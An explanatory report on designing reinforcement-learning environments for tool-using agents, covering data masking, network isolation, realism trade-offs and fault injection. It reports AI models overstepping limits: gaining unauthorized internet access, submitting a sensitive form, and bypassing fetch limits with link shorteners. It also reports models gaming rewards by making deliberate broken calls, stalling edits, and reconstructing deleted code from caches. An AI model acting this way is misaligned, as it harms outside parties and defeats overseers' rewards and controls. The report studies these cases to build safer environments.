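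*ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison between two models whose training differed only in the search tool. The model trained on live Google results was 1.88% more accurate on average across five benchmarks, but training with the local search tool was 13.1 times faster. The paper concludes that the agent learned a general way of searching instead of the quirks of one engine. That may be right, but each model made only one pass through the training data, and a longer run would give an agent more time to adapt to its tool's quirks.

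Training on the live web doesn't always produce a better agent. *SearchGym* (2026) compares two versions of an existing agent, ASearcher, on two benchmarks, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. The web-trained version scored higher on one benchmark (38.8% to 26.2%) and lower on the other (32.0% to 43.0%), and its search fees exceeded $500. SearchGym's own base agent, trained locally, beat both versions on both benchmarks, with scores of 42.7% and 49.0%. The agents' training also differed in other ways, but the result suggests that a well-built local environment can matter more than access to the live web.

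### When a copy goes out of date

Old content need not harm training if the question, the copy and the grader are consistent. One task in *TIMEWARP*, a benchmark described below, asks who the mayor of New York City is, according to the encyclopedia article. The expected answer is Eric Adams, who left office at the end of 2025. The task still rewards looking things up, because an agent that reads the article gets it right and one that answers from more recent knowledge gets it wrong. If someone updated the article but not the grader, an agent that read the article would be marked wrong.

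An outdated interface is a different problem, because the agent learns where to click. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tests this with three local sites: an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop with about 1.18 million products. Each site has six versions. The first five follow web design from its early days to the present, and the sixth is a minimal design. All six versions use the same data and the same 231 goals, for a total of 1,386 tasks, so any change in an agent's score between versions comes from the interface.

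The versions differ in layout and controls as well as appearance. The earliest version of the encyclopedia has its search box at the bottom of the page and no table of contents. On the modern news site, the agent has to click an icon before typing a search, and the modern shop shows pop-up advertisements. The average number of buttons, links and other controls on a shop page ranges from 4.4 to 34.7 across versions.

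The table shows the success rates of a 4-billion-parameter model that reads a text description of each page.

| Training data | Version 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Version 1 only | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Version 5 only | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

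Training on the oldest version barely raised the score on that version and almost halved it on the modern one. An agent trained on an old copy of a website may therefore do worse on the current site than it did before training. The agent trained on five versions did well on the sixth, which it had never seen. But it also had about five times as many examples, and Ishmam and Marino found that scores rose roughly in line with the number of examples, so variety doesn't fully explain the result.

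Agents that rely on screenshots can be more sensitive to page design than agents that read HTML. An untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored between 2.6% and 21.4%, depending on the version of the design, when it worked from screenshots with numbered labels on the controls. It scored between 20.4% and 27.8% when it read the pages' HTML. People solved about 97% of the tasks.

The agents in these experiments learned by copying a stronger model's successful attempts. Reinforcement learning might produce less brittle habits, because the agent also tries routes of its own, but the experiments don't test this. They also don't measure the effect of outdated content, because the content stayed fixed.

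Ishmam and Marino give two reasons against using the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages, as a free source of the same variety. It holds a limited set of saved pages, so an agent that follows a link to an unsaved page gets an error, as in any environment made only of recordings. Even famous sites have gaps. Ishmam and Marino found no individual article pages from the 2001 Wikipedia and had to work out the design of those pages from the main page. The archive also limits the rate of requests, which rules out large parallel runs without permission.

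Keeping several versions of a site takes storage. The Wikipedia copy in the WebArena benchmark occupies 89 gigabytes, so six separate copies would need about half a terabyte. *TIMEWARP* avoids this duplication by using the same database for all versions of a site and changing only the pages that display the data.

### Private data in recordings

A local copy solves the privacy problem only if the data in it is safe to use. Encyclopedia articles usually are, and Zhang and colleagues mention that building their training questions from Wikipedia keeps privacy risks low. A shop's production logs are riskier because a recording of one refund may contain the customer's name and address, part of a card number, the text of a complaint, and the access token that the shop's software used to call the payment service.

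The trained model can also leak the records. Many systems exclude tool responses from the weight update, but they still train the model on its own output. If the model writes a customer's address in a successful `send_email` call, training makes it more likely to write that address again. One rollout probably has little effect, but the risk grows when the same customer appears in thousands of rollouts.

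Builders have three main ways to remove private details, and each affects the task differently.

*Redaction* deletes a value or replaces it with a fixed marker such as "[removed]". It suits passwords and access tokens, which the agent never needs to see. A recorded token that still works is especially dangerous because the agent could use it to reach the real account. Redaction works badly for names and identifiers, since every customer becomes the same "[removed]" and the agent can't tell whose order it is handling.

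*Consistent pseudonyms* replace each value with the same invented one wherever it appears. *Synthetic records* are invented from the start, so no row describes a real customer.

Masked values must be consistent everywhere because services refer to one another's records. Suppose the shop's payment service files payments by customer, so the refund tool needs the customer ID that `get_order` returns. If two teams mask their recordings separately, that ID may no longer match the one in the payment records.

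| Version of the data | Order database | Payment service |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Order 1182, customer C-4471 | $65 payment, customer C-4471 |
| Each team masks its own data | Order 1182, customer C-0093 | $65 payment, customer C-7716 |
| Both teams use the same replacements | Order 1182, customer C-0093 | $65 payment, customer C-0093 |

In the second version, the agent looks up order 1182, finds customer C-0093 and asks the payment service to refund that customer $40. The service has no payment under that ID and returns an error. All 16 attempts fail, so the policy learns nothing from a task that looks valid in both databases.

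The outcome is worse if the agent can find a way around the error. Suppose that in one attempt the agent searches the payment service by amount, finds the $65 payment under C-7716 and refunds $40 from it. The final state matches the grader's expected result, so this attempt gets a large advantage. The policy learns to ignore mismatched customer IDs, and in production it might refund the wrong person.

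Two teams can produce matching pseudonyms without sharing a list of customers if they use a keyed hash:

pseudonym = H(secret key, customer ID)

H is a function that always gives the same output for the same inputs but is impractical to reverse without the key. If customer IDs had six digits and the teams used an ordinary hash, which has no key, an outsider could compute the pseudonyms of all one million possible IDs and look up any customer.

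Masking has to keep other details consistent too. Suppose refunds need a manager's approval after 30 days, and the masking program moves order dates back by 20 days without changing the environment's clock. An order that was 15 days old now appears 35 days old, so the expected refund breaks the shop's rule. A safer method moves all of a customer's dates, including the current date in the task, by the same amount. Customers also mention names and order numbers in their messages, so a program that masks only the database columns will miss them.

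In a replay environment, the builder has to mask the recorded requests as well as the responses. If a stored response contains the masked ID C-0093 but its cache key still contains the original ID C-4471, the agent can never retrieve that response, because the agent has seen only C-0093.

Pseudonyms leave the pattern of each customer's activity intact. Someone who knows that a neighbor bought a lamp, a rug and a harp in the same week could still find the neighbor's record and read the rest. Synthetic records reduce this risk if the program that generates them doesn't copy real ones. They also need the same links between services, so it's best to generate each customer's orders, payments and messages together. They are less realistic because invented customers rarely have the odd histories that make real complaints difficult.

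Most of the systems described so far avoid the problem by using invented customers, public pages or special test accounts. A company with production logs could train agents on masked and synthetic versions of the same tasks, ideally inside its own systems, and compare the results to see whether the realism of the logs is worth the extra risk.

### Stopping actions at the boundary

Masking data doesn't prevent an agent from sending real emails. To contain the agent's actions, builders can combine several barriers so that each covers for a failure in another. For example, if a configuration mistake leaves `issue_refund` connected to the real payment company, another barrier can still block the refund.

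**Blocked outgoing traffic** is the main barrier. The machine or container that runs the agent's tools has no route to the internet, or a network filter outside it allows only a short list of destinations, so the refund request never reaches the company. Cutting the network also exposes missing recordings, so some replay systems do it when they check a recorded session.

**Dummy credentials** help if the filter has a gap. The training environment has a made-up payment key that only the fake service accepts. If a request gets through to the real company, the company doesn't recognize the key and refuses the request.

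**Captured email** makes an email tool appear to work without delivering any messages. A local mail server accepts and stores every message. The agent gets the usual confirmation, and the grader reads the stored message to check the address and content. Customers' addresses can use a domain reserved for examples, such as example.com, so that a message sent out by mistake has no real recipient.

Telling an agent that it is offline does not block its network access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

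The company's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents and missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. A wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning environments. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a model to review. The wider search found no other case of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring about serious incidents in training, but it doesn't show how often milder ones occurred.

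A builder can find such mistakes much more easily before training, by running a test program inside the sandbox that tries to reach an outside server the builder controls. The test is worth repeating after every change to the network. During a run, monitoring can catch mistakes the test missed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

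### Ordinary tasks on real websites

Agents can cause unwanted effects even when their task doesn't involve hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) groups its cases into four kinds. Claude, the company's model, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

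These cases arose in evaluations and internal use, so they don't show how often the same thing happens in reinforcement learning. They are still relevant because training may give similar tasks to a less reliable policy and repeat them far more often.

A Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that the detailed cases came from tasks such as web search, scientific analysis and form filling. In most of them, the model couldn't finish the task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. A reward that depends only on finishing the task would encourage such workarounds. The link-shortening cases also suggest that limits inside a tool are weaker than limits in the network, because the agent chooses the tool's inputs.

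Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. According to the Korean summary, access will stay off until Anthropic has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. The company also thinks clearer instructions about permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the cases. But it points out that real users give ambiguous tasks every day, so clear instructions can't be the only protection.

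### What isolation costs in realism

In the search experiments above, agents trained on local data were usually a few points less accurate than those trained on live search, and sometimes more accurate. Comparable figures for isolating refunds and emails would be hard to get, because the live half of the experiment would require a partly trained agent to issue real refunds and email real people.

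Mocked services and stored responses likely omit some problems that an agent would meet on live systems. Captured email never bounces, so the agent gets no practice at noticing an outdated address. A dummy key never expires, and a local login page never requires a code from the customer's phone. Stored pages always open, whereas Zhang and colleagues could not fetch the main text of nearly 15% of live websites because of anti-bot measures. A builder can add many of these problems to the environment, for example by having the mail server return a few messages as undeliverable.

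Blocking traffic can also teach an agent to avoid the blocked destinations, as broken tools can teach it to avoid tools. If the shop's instructions tell the agent to check a parcel on the carrier's website, that site needs its own stand-in. An error is appropriate only for destinations the agent has no reason to visit. Signs of isolation, such as a strange mail domain, may also help an agent recognize the environment as artificial.

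The grader can still penalize a bad action when its effects are contained. The local mail server keeps a copy of every message, so the grader can give a reward of 0 when the agent emails the wrong customer, even though nobody receives the email. A builder can do the same with the forms in Anthropic's report by putting a sensitive form on a local website, writing a task that doesn't authorize the agent to submit it, and penalizing any submission. The task also needs a way for the agent to earn the full reward, such as stopping to ask for permission.

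## Choosing how real each service should be

A mock email service that never bounces a message is slightly unrealistic, and a builder can fix that with a few lines of code. Closing every such gap to bring the whole environment as close to production as possible makes sense only if the added realism trains a better agent, the builder can afford it, and the agent still gets useful rewards. Each condition holds for only some services.

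### The case for matching production

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, trained its coding model in conditions close to production. The model ran in the same *harness* that customers use, which is the program that supplies the model's instructions, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Each codebase runs in its own virtual machine with a full development environment, so file edits and shell commands really execute.

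Some tools, such as a search that finds code by its meaning, depend on services outside that machine. For these tools, Cursor runs a *shadow deployment*, a separate copy of its production back end, and rollouts call that copy. The copy runs the production code, so nobody has to guess how the services behave. A proxy filters requests to the internet and removes sensitive headers.

A shop could likewise start a second copy of its order software, fill it with invented orders and get the real `get_order`, bugs included. It couldn't do this for payments, because the payment company owns that code. A shadow deployment can be very realistic for services the builder owns, but it doesn't help with the outside services that usually make stand-ins necessary.

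Even Cursor deliberately makes its training environment differ from production. It sets stricter rules for some tools' arguments so that the model learns to call them precisely, and removes other tools to make the model easier to steer.

Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor's engineering work, while Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model it started from, scored 36.0%. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of realism, because Cursor also gave the model a lot of extra training on code. A more suggestive comparison is between Kimi K2.5's scores on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of software repairs, which were 65.1% in Cursor's harness and 73.0% in its makers' own tests. The harness and other test settings probably account for most of that difference, so it makes sense to train a model in the harness it will use.

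Direct comparisons have found smaller benefits from realism. Peng and colleagues' search agent scored 2.4 points higher on average when trained with real calls than with replayed ones. Kar and colleagues found that agents trained on synthetic websites did about as well as those trained on recordings of real sites, or better. It isn't clear which sites were more realistic, since the recordings had real content but the synthetic sites had working shopping baskets.

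### What realism costs

Cursor could afford its set-up partly because it needed most of it anyway. According to AI Engineer's account of a 2025 conference talk, the company was also building Cloud Agents, a product that runs coding agents on remote machines, and it used the same infrastructure for training. Training demand comes in much sharper bursts than customer traffic, and each of Cursor's clusters can start more than 500 virtual machines per second. A company without such a product would have to build this infrastructure for training alone.

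Real services also run in real time. A refund that settles after two days would hold up a rollout for two days, while a fake can move its clock forward and show the settled refund immediately. The fake is less realistic, but it is the only feasible way to let an agent practice following up on refunds thousands of times.

### Training on live users

The most realistic environment is production itself. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor trains on it. Their main reason is that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. Each cycle has four stages:

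1. Cursor serves the current version of the model to customers and collects billions of tokens of their interactions.
2. It converts the customers' reactions into rewards.
3. It updates the model's weights.
4. It runs the new version on its test suites and releases it if there is no significant decline.

A cycle takes about five hours, so the training data comes from interactions with the model version that Cursor is updating, or one very similar.

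Cursor compared versions of an earlier model, Composer 1.5, with real customers and found modest gains. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The comparison doesn't show whether the same effort in simulation would have achieved more.

The model also found ways to exploit the reward. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, and the model learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and a discarded attempt counts as 0. A task with success probability p then has an expected reward of

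p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

At p = 0.2, an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.6, so a broken call is the better choice, as it is whenever p is below one half. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. Discarding attempts is dangerous here for the same reason as with cache misses, except that this policy could control which attempts were discarded.

In another case, the model put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues say that editing rates would have fallen steeply if they hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

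Cursor argues that cheating is harder to get away with in production, because real users notice when the work isn't done. This is true only if the reward reflects what users want. In both cases, the users, tools and code were already real, so a more faithful environment would not have fixed either mistake. Both came from how Cursor turned events into rewards.

Realistic environments can even offer more shortcuts than simplified ones. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a type of synthetic training task in which an agent removes a feature from a real codebase, and the model has to rebuild it and pass the existing tests. The model once worked out a deleted function's signature from a leftover type-checking cache. Another time, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct an interface. Real projects often contain such files, but a simplified imitation might not have included them.

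Live training would work badly for the refund assistant. A shop may not be able to recover a mistaken refund, whereas a programmer can reject a bad edit. If the reward were the absence of complaints, the assistant could earn it by refunding everyone in full. Feedback would also arrive late, because with a new version every five hours, a refund that failed after two days would have come from a model nearly ten versions old.

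### When faults teach recovery and when they hide the reward

Realistic faults make every attempt harder, and GRPO learns only from groups in which some attempts do better than others. Suppose the refund assistant completes 20% of its hardest tasks when nothing goes wrong, each task takes 20 calls, and each call fails with probability f. If the agent recovers from each failure with probability r, its success rate is

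0.2 × (1 − f(1 − r))²⁰

The table shows the share of 16-attempt groups that would contain at least one success.

| Fault rate per call (f) | Agent recovers from 20% of faults | Agent recovers from 80% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 97% |
| 5% | 77% | 94% |
| 10% | 46% | 90% |
| 40% | 0.1% | 46% |

At a fault rate of 10%, an agent that rarely recovers from faults will seldom earn the reward, while a more capable agent will get plenty of useful practice. Agents that are worse at recovering can therefore tolerate fewer faults, even though they need the practice more.

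*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* found a similar limit in practice. The small agent that had coped with a 5% fault rate learned more slowly at 10% and did clearly worse on a test without faults. Difficult tasks had the same effect, even without faults. An agent trained only on the hardest trips solved 25.9% of the test tasks, while one trained on the same number of trips of mixed difficulty solved 49.9%.

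In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested how much noise to add. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with vague or inconsistent users and with tools that failed or returned incomplete, misleading or redundant data. The model attempted each task 64 times, with noise in at most half of the attempts. The algorithm compared noisy attempts only with one another, so bad conditions didn't count against the agent. The table gives success rates on food-delivery tasks.

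| Training | Test with noise | Test without noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| Reinforcement learning without noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Noise in some attempts, at a fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| Noise in some attempts, with rising difficulty | 21.50% | 22.25% |

Training with noise in every attempt was worse than training with none, even on the noisy test. Keeping some attempts clean made a difference of about 8 points on that test, while raising the difficulty gradually added only 1.5. The comparison covers one model and one kind of task. Some of the researchers also helped build the noisy test, so its faults may resemble those used in training.

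Clean attempts may matter less when a model can still easily earn the reward despite the noise. Zhou and colleagues, the AgentRobustBench team, altered all of one model's training examples and only half of another's. The two models scored 46.3% and 46.1%, respectively, on altered tasks. A single correct call still earned full credit despite the alterations.

Random faults have another weakness, which is that they can reward luck. An agent that repeats every failed call looks skilled if the fault happens to clear, and one that sensibly tries another tool looks bad if that tool fails too. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen and colleagues therefore decide before each training episode what kind of recovery it will require:

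| Situation | Example for the refund assistant | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The original tool can still work | The order lookup times out once | Try again |
| One tool is blocked for the whole episode | Lookup by order number is down, but lookup by email works | Switch tools |
| Every route is blocked | Both lookups are down | Stop and hand the case to an employee |

Random faults continue alongside these blocks, but a tool can't fail at random more than twice in a row. The reward also gives partial credit for correct steps. Without partial credit, 38% of the training tasks would have had no variation in reward.

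The reward gives the agent no credit for stopping, even when stopping is right, because Chen and colleagues feared that doing so would teach it to give up too early. For the refund assistant, a grader could reward a handover only when the builder has blocked every route and the agent has tried them. The environment already includes data on which episodes are blocked.

Encouraging persistence can also lead to more wrong calls. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the model trained on altered tasks gave up less often after a failed call and had fewer failures overall, but it made about 462 wrong second calls, compared with 428 for the model trained on unaltered tasks. A wrong call to `issue_refund` can pay the wrong person, so the reward should penalize a wrong refund more than a failure to act.

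If an agent never recovers from faults on its own, reinforcement learning has no success to reinforce, so the model first has to learn from examples of recovery. *PALADIN* (2025), for example, inserted failures into recorded tool-use attempts, cut each recording off at the failure and had GPT-5 write the recovery.

### Simple environments first, realistic ones later

One compromise is to train on cheap imitations first and save realistic services for the end. Early on, the agent is learning tool names and argument formats, which it can learn from almost any reasonable imitation. It also makes the most mistakes then, so using a real service would cost the most and be the most dangerous. Later, more of its errors depend on details that only a faithful service has.

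Using a more realistic service only late in training also takes less time. If only the last 35 of 350 training steps used Stripe's sandbox, their 716,800 calls would take about eight hours at 25 per second, compared with more than three days if the whole run used it. The sandbox's other limits would still apply.

There is more evidence for increasing difficulty gradually than for switching to real services late in training. In the delivery experiment, a gradual increase in noise helped slightly. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* describes a similar schedule, which adds harder noise once the model does nearly as well with the current noise as without it. But its published comparison has no run with constant noise, so the benefit of the schedule is unknown. Both projects used simulated tools throughout, so neither tested a final stage on real services.

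The builder should get a service's rules right from the start, but can add delays, faults and difficult customers later. An agent that has never seen a timeout still makes the calls that can time out, so it can learn to handle timeouts once they are added. A wrong rule does more lasting damage. If a mocked payment service rejects valid partial refunds, the agent learns to avoid them, and even a perfect service introduced later can't correct this because the agent no longer attempts the refunds it would reward.

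### Between a clean imitation and the real service

A builder who can't match a service exactly can vary the imitation instead. *Domain randomization*, a method from robotics, trains a policy in many versions of a simulator, varying details such as lighting or friction. Real conditions are then less likely to fall outside what the policy has practiced. Liu and colleagues recommend the method for language agents but don't test it in training.

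For the refund assistant, the builder might vary the page size from 5 to 50 orders, use several styles of error message, and settle refunds immediately in some tasks and after several days in others. Every attempt in a group should get the same version, as with Sakib's shared fault schedules.

Randomizing a fake service's details is useful when the builder doesn't know them or they vary in production. It is a poor substitute for looking up a fixed rule. Suppose the shop always requires approval for refunds after 30 days, but the fake picks a random limit and doesn't tell the agent. The agent would learn that the limit is unpredictable and might ask for approval on every refund.

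Variation also helps less when it leaves out the problems the agent will later face. Zhou and colleagues tested a model on tools with misleading names or descriptions. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it chose correctly in 18.8% of cases. Training with typing errors and duplicate tools raised this to 23.0%, and training that also included misleading names or descriptions raised it to 30.3% with the same number of examples.

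A builder can use production logs to find which faults to inject and how often they occur, but copying that frequency exactly may give the agent too little practice. Suppose a training step has 1,024 rollouts with one refund call each, 0.5% of these calls time out, and a fifth of the timeouts happen after the refund has gone through. The step would contain about five timeouts, only one of them after a completed refund. The builder could raise the timeout rate to 5% in training and still have a fifth of the timeouts follow a completed refund. They could then test the agent at the original rate to see whether frequent faults have made it waste time checking everything twice.

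When a fake service cuts a list short, it should still give the total if the real service does, as in "10 of 34 orders". An agent that sees only ten orders and no total can't tell that any are missing, so a low reward won't help it learn how to recover.

One environment can also combine tools with different degrees of realism. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, combines real programs for running code with simulated tools whose responses come from fixed rules or language models. This division is sensible because code can run safely in a container and gives exact results. A shop environment could similarly combine recorded help pages with a programmed payment service. PROVE objects that a cache needs a response for every possible call, but this is a much smaller problem for a few hundred help pages than for refunds.

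Any of these imitations can go out of date. To detect this, the builder can send a fixed set of harmless calls to the real service every day and compare the responses with the imitation's. If a change affects 5% of such calls, 50 varied calls have a 92% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Comparing the agent's scores would take hundreds of rollouts and might still miss the change.

Cursor tests its model during training against a fixed version of the production back end and editor. This makes scores comparable over time, so a drop probably comes from the model. But tests against a fixed version can't detect changes in the live product, so the daily calls have to go to the current service. It also helps to run a few complete tasks on dedicated test accounts, as long as the builder never trains on them.

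### A decision for each of the refund assistant's services

Suppose the shop runs its own order software and pays outside companies to process payments and deliver parcels. Customers write to the assistant, which can also search the shop's help pages for the refund rules. The table gives plausible conditions for such a shop.

| Service | Do calls change state? | How varied are requests? | What would an error cost? | How fast does the real service change? | Choice |
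|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order database | Lookups don't, but refunds change later lookups | Any order or customer | A refund based on wrong facts | With each software release | A second copy of the shop's software, with synthetic orders |
| Payment service | Yes | Few types of request, but many amounts and histories | Lost money | Slowly | A stateful fake, checked against the company's sandbox |
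| Email | Yes | Free text | A message to the wrong person | Very slowly | Real mail software that captures every message |
| Parcel tracking | No | One request per parcel | A wrong decision about a late delivery | Data hourly, format rarely | Recorded responses, tied to the date in each task |
| Help pages | No | Free-text searches | A refund that breaks the rules | Whenever the shop changes its policy | A local search index of the real pages |
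| Customer | Yes, since each reply affects the next | Almost unlimited | A frustrated customer or a wrong refund | Slowly | A language model, with the facts of the case stored in a program |

The payment service deserves the most work because its calls change state and its errors cost money. Its sandbox is too slow and too hard to reset to use for a whole training run, but it is good enough to check a fake against. Recordings would be a poor choice because the right response to a refund depends on every earlier refund of the same payment.

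Parcel tracking is the best candidate for replay because the agent can't move a parcel and each parcel needs only a few recorded responses. The recordings have to match the date in the task, or a parcel might appear to arrive before the shop sends it. If the agent can enter any tracking number, the environment also needs a realistic error for numbers that don't exist.

Simulating the customer is the least certain choice. The program can keep the facts consistent, such as which lamp broke and when it arrived, while the model varies the wording and reveals details only when the agent asks. But a simulated customer may still be more patient than a real one.

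For each choice, the builder needs a test that could prove it wrong and a plan for what to do then.

| Service | Result that would show the choice is wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Order database | The agent often fails on live orders with long or unusual histories | Add synthetic orders with similar histories, and update the copy with each release |
| Payment service | The fake and the sandbox disagree after the same sequence of refunds, disputes and retries | Correct the rule, then add tasks that require the affected action if the agent has stopped attempting it |
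| Email | Live messages bounce, and the agent doesn't react | Return some captured messages as undeliverable |
| Parcel tracking | The current policy often asks for unrecorded parcels, or the live format has changed | Record the missing responses, or write a small fake if misses continue |
| Help pages | A daily comparison finds a changed rule | Update the index, the tasks and the grader together |
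| Customer | The agent does much worse when employees play the customer | Make the simulator less patient and less forthcoming, and let it abandon the conversation |

Before the assistant issues refunds by itself, employees can review the refunds it proposes for real complaints. They send the correct ones to the payment company and record the mistakes, which show where the training environment needs work. If they find no mistakes in 300 varied proposals, the true error rate is probably below 1%. At 1,000 refunds a week averaging $40 each, a 1% error rate would cost about $400 a week if every mistake lost the full refund. A more faithful payment replica that cost $20,000 and prevented all those losses would take 50 weeks to pay for itself, so the shop might do better to keep the simpler fake and have employees continue to approve the largest refunds.
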